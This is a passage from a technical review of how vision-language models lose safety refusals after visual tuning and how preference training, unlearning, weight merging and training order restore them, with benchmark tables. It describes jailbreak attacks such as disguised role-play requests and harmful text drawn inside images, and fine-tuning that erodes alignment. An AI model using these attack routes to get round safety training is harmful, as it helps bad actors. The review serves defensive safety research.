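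Freezing the language model offered little protection in these tests. InstructBLIP, whose language model is frozen, gave toxic replies to almost all of the images in the test by Xu and colleagues. It also answered many of the harmful requests in VLGuard's test set, as did the other nine VLMs that Zong and colleagues tested. Llama 3.2 Vision, a later model with the same kind of adapter as Llama 3, lost about as many refusals to images as the other recent models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Partial freezing did little better, with an ASR of 91.5% on images. Lee and colleagues suggest that the safety knowledge it preserves is mostly about text.

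Freezing lets developers work on the two failures separately. If safety training on images updates only the image-side weights, it can't make the model refuse harmless text prompts more often, as training on VLGuard alone did. Meta's preference training shows that this kind of update is practical, although the examples Meta describes are about accuracy rather than refusals.

LLaVA-1.5 is convenient for studying the remaining problem because after its first training stage it can already process images, but Vicuna's weights are unchanged. Running VLSafe on that version, with and without images, would show how much of the 60-point image effect exists before those weights change. The projector has learned only from captions at that stage, so the scoring would have to separate harmful replies from irrelevant descriptions of the picture.

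## Can preference training, unlearning or weight merging restore refusals?

All three methods can make a VLM refuse more harmful text requests, but there is little evidence that they restore the backbone's own refusals. Preference training on text recovers a modest part of the lost safety, while training on image-text preferences recovers more but makes the model refuse many harmless requests. Unlearning with text data helps against text attacks and some image attacks. Weight merging has the best published scores, with an attack success rate on text below 1%, but it requires a model that has already been safety-tuned. Restoring the backbone's original weights has been promising in text-only models, but no study seems to have measured how it affects a VLM's refusals.

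### Preference training on Tulu-2-VL

A supervised safety example shows the model one good reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, and minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model gives a reply, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β sets the strength. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the bracket equals 20, and with β at 0.1 the loss is 0.13. The frozen copy limits how far the model drifts, but here it is normally the finished VLM, so nothing pulls the model back towards its backbone.

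Lee and colleagues applied DPO to Tulu-2-VL, which they built from the language model Tulu-2 7B using the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Tulu-2 has the same architecture as Llama 2-Chat but has had only supervised training, so earlier preference training can't confound the results. One run used SafeRLHF, a text-only safety preference dataset, and the other used SPA-VL, which pairs questions with images. Each run took about 18 hours on four H100 GPUs. All figures in the table are percentages.

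| Training | SORRY-Bench, ASR | WildJailbreak, ASR | Text average, ASR | Images, ASR | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Text preferences | 19.6 | 43.7 | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Image-text preferences | 4.6 | 25.4 | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

The 19.5% may be a misprint, because the weighting that reproduces the other text averages (about 0.88 on WildJailbreak) gives 23% for that row. With either figure, the image-text data lowered the ASR on text much more than the text data did, but also nearly tripled refusals of harmless questions.

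The earlier logistic measure m, the tendency to refuse minus the tendency to answer, helps separate selective refusal from general caution. Training on text preferences raised m by about 1.0 on harmful prompts and 0.3 on safe ones, so the gain was mostly specific to harmful prompts. Training on image-text preferences raised it by 1.8 to 2.0 on harmful prompts and 1.5 on safe ones, so much of that gain could be general caution.

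Lee and colleagues don't report Tulu-2's own ASR, so we can't calculate what share of the text-only loss DPO recovered in these runs. They do report it for Vicuna 7B, which they used to repeat the experiment. Vicuna's ASR was 11.6% and its VLM's was 58.7%. Training on text preferences lowered the VLM's ASR to 47.7%, recovering 23% of the loss, and training on image-text preferences lowered it to 33.9%, recovering 53%. But the model trained on image-text preferences refused 57% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 27.3% for Vicuna. Its m also rose more on safe prompts (1.4) than on harmful ones (1.0), so it is a poor example of restored refusals.

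Image understanding held up fairly well in the Tulu-2 runs. With image-text preferences, MMBench and SEEDBench scores changed by a point or less, but MME fell from 63.2% to 50.2%, a much smaller drop than after post-hoc training on VLGuard.

### What SPA-VL adds

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report far better results from the same image-text data. They searched a large web collection for images matching 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini wrote an easy question about each image, then turned it into a harder question and a statement. Twelve VLMs supplied replies, and GPT-4V chose the better reply in each pair after seeing the pair in both orders. The training set has 93,258 questions. A safety classifier flagged 42% of the rejected replies as unsafe, but also 12% of the chosen ones, so some pairs teach the model to prefer a harmful reply to a worse one.

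The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5 7B after training with DPO and with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. Each model was tested with and without the extra line that asks for agreement. Before this training, the two rates were 98.1% and 99.8%.

| Preference samples | DPO, plain | DPO, extra line | PPO, plain | PPO, extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
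| 100 | 97.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| 1,000 | 91.5 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 36.2 | 85.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 17.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 90,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The starting ASR of 98% is very odd, because Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B answered only 6% of plain AdvBench requests. The scoring doesn't count everything as harmful, since Qwen-VL-Chat got 1.9% on the same test. Perhaps the prompt lacked LLaVA's usual chat template or system prompt. Most of the 98-point improvement can't be a recovery of what visual instruction tuning removed, because Vicuna answers only about 3% of these requests before that tuning. The table is better evidence about how much training data is needed. A thousand preference samples did almost nothing, whereas a small number of VLGuard examples was enough to stop LLaVA-1.5 answering plain requests,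 though from a much lower starting ASR.

How much the two replies in a pair differ in safety also matters. With about 10,000 samples, the ASR with the extra line was 65% after training on pairs from only the three safest models, 61% with pairs from only the five least safe, and 6.5% with pairs from all twelve. This makes sense because DPO learns from the difference between two replies, so it learns little when both are equally safe.

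In another test, the team trained the language model either alone or together with the projector. Training the projector made almost no difference on AdvBench, as expected, since those prompts never pass through it. On MM-SafetyBench's hardest image category, the ASR was 5.4% with the projector frozen and 1.2% with it trained. The percentages imply 168 prompts per category, so the gap is only seven prompts.

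GPT-4 judged the trained models more helpful as the data grew, but it scored helpfulness and safety together, and the main tests include no test of over-refusal such as XSTest. Lee and colleagues found over-refusal with the same data, so these models may also refuse harmless requests.

### Unlearning harmful answers from text

Unlearning makes particular outputs less likely. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether unlearning on text alone could make a VLM safe with images as well. They minimised

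loss = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + KL

L_harm is the next-token loss on a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, and training raises it because of the minus sign. Training also lowers L_refuse, the same loss on a refusal of that prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from those of the original VLM.

The first term has no lower bound. Raising L_harm from 10 to 100 lowers the total loss by 45, so training could keep reducing the loss long after the model had stopped giving the harmful answer, and damage its other abilities. The KL term is meant to limit that damage. Chen and colleagues, who proposed unlearning to address VLGuard's first-word cues, used two other methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works like DPO but uses only the rejected reply, and its updates shrink once that reply has become unlikely. Representation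 misdirection (RMU) disrupts the hidden states that harmful inputs produce. Both performed well in their tests, which used image prompts.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained LoRA matrices in the language model on text alone, using harmful pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary questions from TruthfulQA. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on image data, either by unlearning or by supervised tuning towards refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of LLaVA-1.5 7B in percent, measured first with Llama-Guard and then by checking for refusal phrases. Jailbreak in Pieces and miniJailbreakV are sets of attacks combining text and images.

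| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF test, text | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 / 48.4 | 75.7 / 91.0 | 37.5 / 66.4 |
| Unlearning, text | 6.0 / 3.6 | 7.5 / 8.0 | 1.8 / 5.1 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.1 / 31.6 | 28.5 / 43.8 | 21.0 / 33.4 |
| Supervised, FigStep images | 15.1 / 43.3 | 61.1 / 89.6 | 38.2 / 58.6 |
| Supervised, JailbreakV images | 9.8 / 24.4 | 7.9 / 8.3 | 6.8 / 0.0 |

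Text unlearning did best on text attacks and about as well as the best image-trained model on image attacks. It took 2.2 hours of training instead of roughly 14. Accuracy on questions about images stayed at about 68%. Results were similar for a second model, LLaVA-1.6 with a Mistral backbone.

The prompts in the text column are a fairly easy test because they come from the same dataset as the training data. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test Vicuna either, so the fall from 48% to 4% might mean that training restored lost refusals or that it added new ones.

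It's also unclear how much the unlearning term contributes. The second term is ordinary safety tuning, and the main experiments don't include a model trained on the same text with that term but without the unlearning term. The two runs on FigStep compare unlearning with supervised tuning on the same harmful data, and unlearning had the lower ASR throughout. But FigStep is a small set of image attacks, so we can't infer much from it about how supervised tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF would have done.

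### Did text training really carry over to images?

The image results seem to contradict two earlier findings. After Zong and colleagues safety-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on text alone, it still answered 85% of VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless images and 87% of FigStep's requests. Training Tulu-2-VL on SafeRLHF's text preferences also barely changed its image ASR, although SafeRLHF is closely related to the data used for unlearning.

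*VLSBench* (2024) offers one explanation for why text-only training worked about as well as training with images on many image benchmarks. The written questions in those benchmarks already reveal the danger, so a model can refuse without using the picture. On a new set of about 2,200 image-text pairs whose text does not reveal the danger, training with images worked better.

This fits some of the conflicting results. One prompt from Jailbreak in Pieces asks how to plant the pictured objects on a plane and escape undetected, which a model can refuse without seeing the objects. Another asks only how to make the objects in the image. That text is harmless by itself, but the model apparently still began to refuse the prompt after unlearning. When VLGuard pairs a harmless image with a harmful request, the harm is in the text, yet text-only tuning hardly helped.

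The type of image explains more. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same three-term loss on three VLMs. Text unlearning lowered the ASR on ordinary harmful images to as little as 0.4%, but up to 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviour returned when they drew the harmful request as text inside an image. FigStep also puts the request in an image as text, which helps explain its 87% after text-only tuning.

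It's also possible that the unlearned model became more likely to refuse any instruction that comes with an image, even harmless ones. One test would be to show it a picture of a birthday cake and ask how to make the objects in it. The accuracy score wouldn't reveal this problem, because it comes from short factual questions about pictures.

Transfer from images to text matters more for text refusals. Balaji and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 still had a text ASR of 13.9% after unlearning on images alone. Their method, CrossInf, uses a small set of text prompts to estimate which blocks of the network most affect the transfer, then concentrates the unlearning on those blocks. It cut the text ASR to 1.4% without training on the text prompts. As with the other unlearning work, one would have to measure over-refusal on harmless text that looks dangerous before calling this a repair.

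### Merging two tuned models

Weight merging needs no further training once the ingredients exist. Lee and colleagues started from the VLM they had made from Llama 2-Chat and used two tuned copies of it. One was the post-hoc model trained on VLGuard, which rarely gives harmful replies but refuses too much. The other had trained on ordinary conversations about images. They combined each pair of corresponding weights as

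θ(merged) = α · θ(safety-tuned) + (1 − α) · θ(chat-tuned)

Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the VLM, 0.50 after safety tuning and 0.25 after chat tuning. With α at 0.4, the merged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. This can also be written as the VLM's weight plus a share of each change, or 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.05. *VFA* (2026), a paper on adding languages to VLMs, writes weight averaging in this second form. It shows that the merged model keeps all of the visual tuning and adds 40% of the safety update and 60% of the chat update, without mixing in Llama 2-Chat's original weights.

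Lee and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on 0.4. The merged model had an ASR of 0.31% on text and 0.72% with images, and scored 61.6% on image understanding. To compare models, they averaged accuracy with 100% minus the mean of the two ASRs:

½ × [ (100 − (0.31 + 0.72)/2) + 61.6 ] = ½ × (99.485 + 61.6) ≈ 80.5

They also tested two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE. TIES drops the smallest changes, then picks a sign for each weight and discards changes of the opposite sign. In the example, it might keep the +0.20 and drop the −0.05. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and scales up the rest to compensate.

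| Merge | Combined score | Image understanding | Text, ASR | Images, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80.5 | 61.6 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| TIES | 79.8 | 60.7 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| DARE | 79.9 | 61.1 | 0.93 | 1.37 |
| Safety-tuned model and Tulu-2-VL | 80.3 | 61.6 | 1.22 | 1.79 |
| Linear merge and Tulu-2-VL | 81.1 | 63.2 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

The three methods are within a point of each other, too close to rank from what appear to be single merges. The fourth row is perhaps more surprising. Tulu-2-VL had an ASR of 65% on text and a different chat model as its backbone, yet merging it with the safety-tuned model left an ASR of about 1%. (The printed 80.3 for that row recomputes as 80.0.)

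### Is merging the best choice?

Lee and colleagues call merging an "optimal solution" and describe the merged model as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative beats it on one measure without losing on another. This is a weak claim, because the mixed model is also Pareto-optimal, since it scored higher on image understanding, at 64.1%. The last model in the table, made by merging the merged model again, has the best result on their combined score.

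The combined score also leaves out over-refusal. A model could refuse every text prompt, including harmless ones, without lowering its score, as long as it still answered the image questions. The published tables give no XSTest result for the merged Llama 2-Chat version.

The choice of α is a smaller problem. Lee and colleagues chose it using the same benchmarks on which they report the result. This slightly favours merging, but adjusting a single number leaves limited room for overfitting. The Vicuna version is a better check, assuming they kept α at 0.4.

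| Model built on Vicuna 7B | Text, ASR | Images, ASR | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 | 61.1 |
| Chat-tuned | 57.6 | 93.1 | 24.7 | 61.9 |
| Safety-tuned | 1.03 | 1.11 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| Merged | 0.79 | 1.12 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

Merging lowered image understanding by nearly 12 points here, compared with about 3 for Llama 2-Chat, but the refusal results are the best in the paper. The merged model answered a smaller share of harmful text prompts than Vicuna did (11.6%) and refused about the same share of harmless ones as Vicuna did (27.3%).

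This result is good enough to need an explanation. If the tendency to refuse changed in proportion to the weights, a 40:60 merge would answer about 16% of the harmful prompts and refuse about 59% of the safe ones. Behaviour need not change linearly with the weights, and merging may well preserve real recognition of harm while reducing blanket refusals. But vague or incoherent replies would produce the same two figures, since a classifier wouldn't call them harmful and a search for refusals wouldn't find any. Reading a hundred replies to XSTest would distinguish between these explanations.

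Lee and colleagues report only average benchmark scores for the merged models, so separate scores would also help. If the merged Vicuna model scored about 60% on MMBench and SEEDBench, its average would imply an MME score of about 28%, well below chance. That would suggest it inherited the format problem that probably caused the safety-tuned model's MME collapse. A developer could fix a format problem much more easily than lost knowledge about images.

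The most important missing comparison is between merging and adding ordinary samples to the safety training data. The safety-tuned model in the merge apparently trained on VLGuard alone, which causes over-refusal. Zong and colleagues avoided most of this by adding 5,000 ordinary samples to the VLGuard training run, whereas merging adds ordinary conversations through a second model's weights. Until someone tests both methods on WildJailbreak and XSTest, it's hard to say whether merging does anything that those 5,000 samples don't. Merging also takes two training runs if a developer has neither model.

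### Putting the backbone's weights back

A more literal way to restore refusals is to merge the VLM's language model with its own backbone:

θ(merged) = θ(backbone) + (1 − λ) · [θ(VLM) − θ(backbone)]

Setting λ to 1 restores the original backbone, including its refusals on text, and setting it to 0.5 halves every weight change from visual tuning. This is a gradual version of freezing the language model. It would need no safety data, but it could make LLaVA-1.5 safer than Vicuna only by luck. Image understanding might also suffer, because the projector was trained to work with the fully tuned weights.

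Developers already merge text models into VLMs to preserve language ability. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) does this, citing Aya Vision as an earlier example, but it doesn't aim to restore refusals. *BYOL* (2026) comes a little closer to safety, in text-only models, by measuring bias and toxicity, though not whether a model refuses harmful requests. After adapting Gemma 3 to Chichewa and Māori, its developers merged the result with the original instruction-tuned model. The merged models had bias and toxicity scores close to the original's, while the unmerged ones had the worst scores.

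Other methods restore only selected weights. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges a fine-tuned text model with a safety-aligned one only in layers where fine-tuning has moved the weights away from the safe direction. On a Llama 3.1 model tuned for school maths, this gave fewer harmful replies than the original chat model and an accuracy of 78.5%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's. *LSSF* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a safe model by harmful fine-tuning and takes the difference between their weights, called a safety vector. It adds only the low-rank part of this vector to the damaged model. The rest seems to impair general abilities.

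*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025), the closest work on VLMs, addresses safety lost through pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. Its method finds the attention heads whose removal most changes replies to malicious instructions, then restores the pruned neurons that matter for safety within those heads. Visual instruction tuning changes weights without deleting them, so adapting the method would require choosing which changes to undo.

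Safety may not separate so neatly from a model's other abilities. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests whether the main directions of the weight changes from safety training form a separate safety region. It finds that they don't, so adding back a safety vector may also alter other abilities. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which common merging methods combined individually safe models into badly misaligned ones. A low ASR in both original models therefore doesn't guarantee a low ASR in the merged model.

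A very small amount of safety training may also make merging unnecessary. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples brought the ASR of text models back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Visual instruction tuning uses 665,000 samples, so a VLM could need considerably more safety examples. When Lee and colleagues mixed about 3,000 safety pairs into the training data, the text ASR was still 45%.

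## Does it help to do safety training after vision has been added?

Safety training probably helps when it comes last, because it can restore refusals that visual tuning removed, and no later stage follows to remove them again. But this doesn't guarantee a safe model. Phi-3-Vision, a Microsoft VLM from 2024, had safety training that covered images, yet it gave harmful replies to most of the disguised text requests in one test. A 2026 Phi model with safety data in its last stage rarely gives unsafe replies to text, but its safety results don't include a matching figure for its language backbone, so we can't tell how much the training order contributed. Further tuning can also weaken a finished model's safety training, whatever the training order.

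### Three orders of training

In the LLaVA recipe, the backbone learns to refuse before vision is added. Visual instruction tuning then updates the same weights thousands of times under a loss that doesn't reward refusing. The danger comes more from those updates than from the order itself. Meta's Llama 3 vision models also add vision to a chat model that already refuses, but they keep the chat model's weights frozen.

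A developer can instead add vision first and do the safety training last. In practice, developers often start with a chat model that has already been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the full sequence is safety training, vision training, then more safety training. The last round can include harmful requests with images, which the language model couldn't process during its original safety training.

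The third option is to train on images and text together from an early stage and do safety training at the end, so that there are no earlier refusals for visual training to weaken. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, describe a related design called early fusion, in which a single network processes image patches and text tokens from the first layer. They expect it to link images and text more tightly but to need much more computing, memory and data, and they chose a LLaVA-style design with a separate vision encoder. A model with a separate encoder can also be trained on images early, so this option doesn't require early fusion. Refusals learned from text might carry over to images better in a model that has always handled both, but this is a guess.

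The third order also makes the text-only loss hard to define, because there is no earlier chat model to compare the VLM with. The closest substitute would be a text-only model of the same size with the same safety training.

### Why the last stage has an advantage

The logistic measure m, the tendency to refuse minus the tendency to answer, helps to explain the advantage. If the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability σ(m), the loss on a safety example for that prompt is −log σ(m), and the strength with which training pushes m upwards is

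1 − σ(m)

Suppose safety training has raised m to 3, so that the model refuses 95% of the time, and visual tuning then lowers m to 1, which reduces refusals to 73%. Nothing in the visual loss pushes m back up. If safety examples come next, they push m up with a strength of 0.27 at first, falling to 0.05 by the time m is back at 3. If visual tuning had lowered m to −2, the initial push would have been 0.88. Safety examples push harder when visual tuning has removed more refusals, so the final result depends much less on the damage done earlier.

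This argument applies only to prompts that resemble the safety examples. We can infer little from it about disguised requests if the data contain none, and the same training can raise m on harmless prompts too. Visual skills can also weaken during a later training stage that doesn't use them. Aneja and colleagues raise this concern about VLMs that learn to reason only after learning to handle images.

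Lee and colleagues and Zong and colleagues came closest to testing this. Both teams compared mixing VLGuard into the visual data with training on it afterwards. Training on it afterwards lowered the text ASR much further in Lee and colleagues' study but caused heavy over-refusal. In Zong and colleagues' study, it made little difference. Neither team tested the same safety data before adding vision, and they couldn't have with VLGuard, because a backbone can't train on images before it has a vision encoder. Comparing all three positions would require text-only safety data.

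### Phi-3-Vision and other models from 2024

Lee and colleagues also tested VLMs that other developers had released. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Text, ASR | Images, ASR | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 55.8 | 90.5 | 13.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 56.1 | 91.7 | 12.0 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 85.5 | 97.7 | 4.4 |

Lee and colleagues present these results as evidence that safety degradation is common among open VLMs. But these are absolute rates, and we can't tell how much of the problem visual tuning caused without the backbones' rates on the same prompts.

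Phi-3-Vision had some safety training, despite its 85.5%. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct* model card, the model was trained with supervised tuning and DPO, partly to ensure "robust safety measures". The card also mentions safety training that steers the model away from identifying people in pictures. A model can hardly learn that from text alone, so at least part of the safety training must have happened during or after vision training.

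The language-only Phi-3 models also had thorough safety training. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) describe a "break-fix" cycle in which one team attacked the model, others created new training data to address the weaknesses, and the model went through another round of DPO. They report that repeated rounds greatly reduced harmful output. Phi-3-Vision contains the smallest of these models, Phi-3 Mini, but the model card doesn't specify whether vision training started from the version with this safety training or an earlier one. If it started from an earlier version, the 85.5% may include no text-only loss.

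The high rate is partly due to the prompts. If WildJailbreak has the same weight in Phi-3-Vision's text average as in Llama 2-Chat's, about 0.88, Phi-3-Vision must have failed on 84% to 97% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. Its failure rate on SORRY-Bench's plain requests could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%. So Microsoft's safety training may have worked on plain requests and failed on role-plays, much as mixed training on VLGuard did.

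Phi-3-Vision was also unusually willing to answer in general. Its m is about 1.5 lower than LLaVA-NeXT 8B's on the harmful prompts and 1.2 lower on XSTest's safe prompts. Most of the gap on harmful prompts could therefore come from a general readiness to answer, and only a small part from a weaker ability to recognize harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the harmful and safe prompts come from different benchmarks.

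### What Microsoft changed in later Phi models

For the next version, Phi-3.5-Vision, Microsoft used safety data in both supervised tuning and DPO. This was a mixture of text-only safety data and in-house data with images (Abdin, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-3 Technical Report*). Microsoft also tested a version of the model without this safety training, scoring both versions from 0 to 10, where higher is safer.

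| Test | Without safety training | With safety training | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's internal test | 7.06 | 8.16 | 8.55 |
| RTVLM | 3.56 | 5.44 | 6.81 |
| VLGuard | 4.66 | 9.10 | 8.90 |

Safety training helped on all three tests, and on VLGuard it took the model from below LLaVA-1.6 (5.62) to slightly above GPT-4V. The team had built its image data around the kinds of harm that public and internal benchmarks cover, so these tests probably overstate the benefit. All three tests use images, so they can't show whether the text-only safety data restored refusals on text. The comparison also doesn't test whether the order of training matters, because one version had safety training and the other didn't.

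Abdin and colleagues give examples of harmful requests that the finished model still answered, such as reading certain kinds of captcha, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. They trace this partly to ordinary instruction tuning, which taught the model to read text in images. A captcha request closely resembles the thousands of harmless reading tasks in such data, so the model is likely to treat it the same way. Moving safety training to the end wouldn't remove that resemblance, although examples of refused captchas might teach the model the difference.

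Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, from March 2026, was trained in three stages, with its dedicated safety data in the last. It is built on Phi-4-Reasoning, a text model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | What training updates | Samples | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Captions | Projector | 2.0M | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 2. Visual instruction tuning | All parts | 62.8M | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
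| 3. Long documents, several images, safety | All parts | 3.2M | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Stage two has the same peak learning rate as LLaVA-1.5's and more than 90 times as many samples, so it could easily have weakened the backbone's refusals. Phi-4-Reasoning derives from Phi-4, which did have refusals that further training could weaken. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes safety training on preference data, and on a jailbreak test where lower is safer, Phi-4 scored 0.073, compared with 0.13 for Llama 3 8B.

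The safety data in stage three include VLGuard, Hateful Memes, WildGuard, Think-in-Safety and examples that Microsoft generated. WildGuard is a text dataset, so the mixture covers both text-only inputs and inputs with images, a combination that neither Lee and colleagues nor Zong and colleagues tried. Aneja and colleagues don't seem to disclose how much of the stage's data is safety data. VLGuard's roughly 3,000 pairs, if used once, would make up about one in a thousand of the stage's samples. The learning rate is also nearly 30 times lower than in stage two, so this training is much gentler than the concentrated round on VLGuard that made Lee and colleagues' model refuse so many harmless questions.

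Microsoft reports that the finished model gave unsafe replies to 1.4% of text prompts and 4.5% of prompts with images. The separate rates are useful because a combined rate could hide a failure on text. But Microsoft describes the tests very briefly, and the two rates may come from different requests, so images don't necessarily explain the 3-point gap. Microsoft also tested how easily jailbreaks worked but didn't give a separate rate for them, so the 1.4% can't be compared with Phi-3-Vision's 85.5%, which mostly reflects disguised requests.

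The safety results also don't include a refusal rate on harmless requests for Phi-4-reasoning-vision. The model was trained on both VLGuard and Think-in-Safety, and tuning a Qwen3-VL model on either dataset made it refuse most of the harmless prompts in MOSSBench. Phi-4-reasoning-vision's low learning rate and large amount of ordinary training data probably prevented such extreme over-refusal, but confirming this would require that refusal rate.

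The missing figures that matter most for judging the order of training are the text rates for Phi-4-Reasoning and for the model after stage two. The published rate of 1.4% after the last stage is consistent with very different values for these. If they were 1% and 10%, the last stage would have repaired nearly all of a 9-point loss, but if they were 1% and 1.5%, there would have been almost nothing to repair.

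### Safety training in Gemma

Google's Gemma 3 probably belongs to the third group, whose training includes images from an early stage. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) presents image understanding as new to the model family. The chat version's post-training includes reinforcement learning with rewards for safety, so the safety training acts on a model that can already process images.

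*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtered training data and safety measures during training. Google tested the models without external safety filters, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour. Gemma 4 improved on earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, while unjustified refusals stayed low.

This is good evidence that Gemma became safer from one generation to the next, but weak evidence about how the order of training affects safety. Gemma 3 is itself a VLM, so the comparison doesn't measure how adding vision affects a text model's refusals. The two generations also differ in data, architecture and safety measures, any of which could explain the improvement.

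### What happens when someone tunes a finished VLM again?

Safety training is no longer the last stage once somebody tunes the model again. Anyone can tune an open-weight model, and a company that adapts one to its own documents or products will often have to.

Training on harmful data after vision has been added can do a lot of damage. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a leading question and a racist answer. They used LoRA for a single pass of about 375 updates. They then gave the model ordinary prompts on unrelated subjects, 150 in text alone and 250 with images, and another model scored the replies for misalignment from 0 to 100. The tuned model answered each prompt three times, and only the worst reply counted.

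| LoRA rank | Text prompts | Prompts with images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 39.1 |
| 128 | 41.2 | 70.7 |

The untuned model scored 1.4 on the image prompts. With a small LoRA, the damage appeared only when the prompt included an image, so a developer who checked only text prompts would have missed it. With a larger LoRA, the damage also appeared on text prompts, even though every training example had included an image.

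The scores don't measure lost refusals, because the test prompts were harmless. The gap between text and image scores is also hard to interpret, because the two sets contain different prompts and the judge's instructions count misdescribing a picture as a sign of misalignment. In one example, the tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the image and scored 95. That kind of error can't occur on a text prompt, so some of the gap may come from poorer image descriptions.

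Gulati and Raval also report that a mixture with only 10% harmful data raised the image score to 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. They give the same score and margin for the rank-8 model trained on harmful data alone. Two runs would rarely agree so closely, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The claim about small amounts of harmful data therefore needs checking.

The test of benign data starts from the damaged model. Tuning that model on about 2,000 safe samples from BeaverTails-V lowered its image score from 70.7 to 40.8, which suggests that safe data from another subject can undo part of the harm. The test doesn't show what benign tuning does to an undamaged model, which is the more common starting point. BeaverTails-V is also a safety dataset, so its safe answers may include refusals that an ordinary visual dataset would lack. The paper's own face dataset has a safe answer for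 every question, and tuning the original Gemma on those answers would have been an easy control.

There is little other evidence on benign tuning. Extra tuning on ordinary conversations about images hardly changed the text ASR of Lee and colleagues' Vicuna-based VLM, but that model had already lost most of its refusals of these requests and had received no safety training after vision was added. MMAligner's repair is closer to that case, and 1,000 ordinary LLaVA examples were enough to undo part of it. Refusals added late can evidently fade under harmless visual tuning, at least for requests with images.

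If a VLM's safety training comes last and the model is then tuned on a benign visual task, it seems likely to refuse fewer harmful text-only requests too. Llama 2-Chat's safety training also came last, and it became more harmful after tuning on harmless text instructions. No study seems to have tested this on a VLM.

Teaching a finished VLM to reason is further tuning, so it carries the same risk. Aneja and colleagues avoided a separate reasoning stage by starting from a backbone that could already reason and including written-out reasoning in about 20% of the training mixture. This let them add the safety data after both vision and reasoning. A developer who adds reasoning to a VLM that already refuses would need to retest its refusals and might need another round of safety training.
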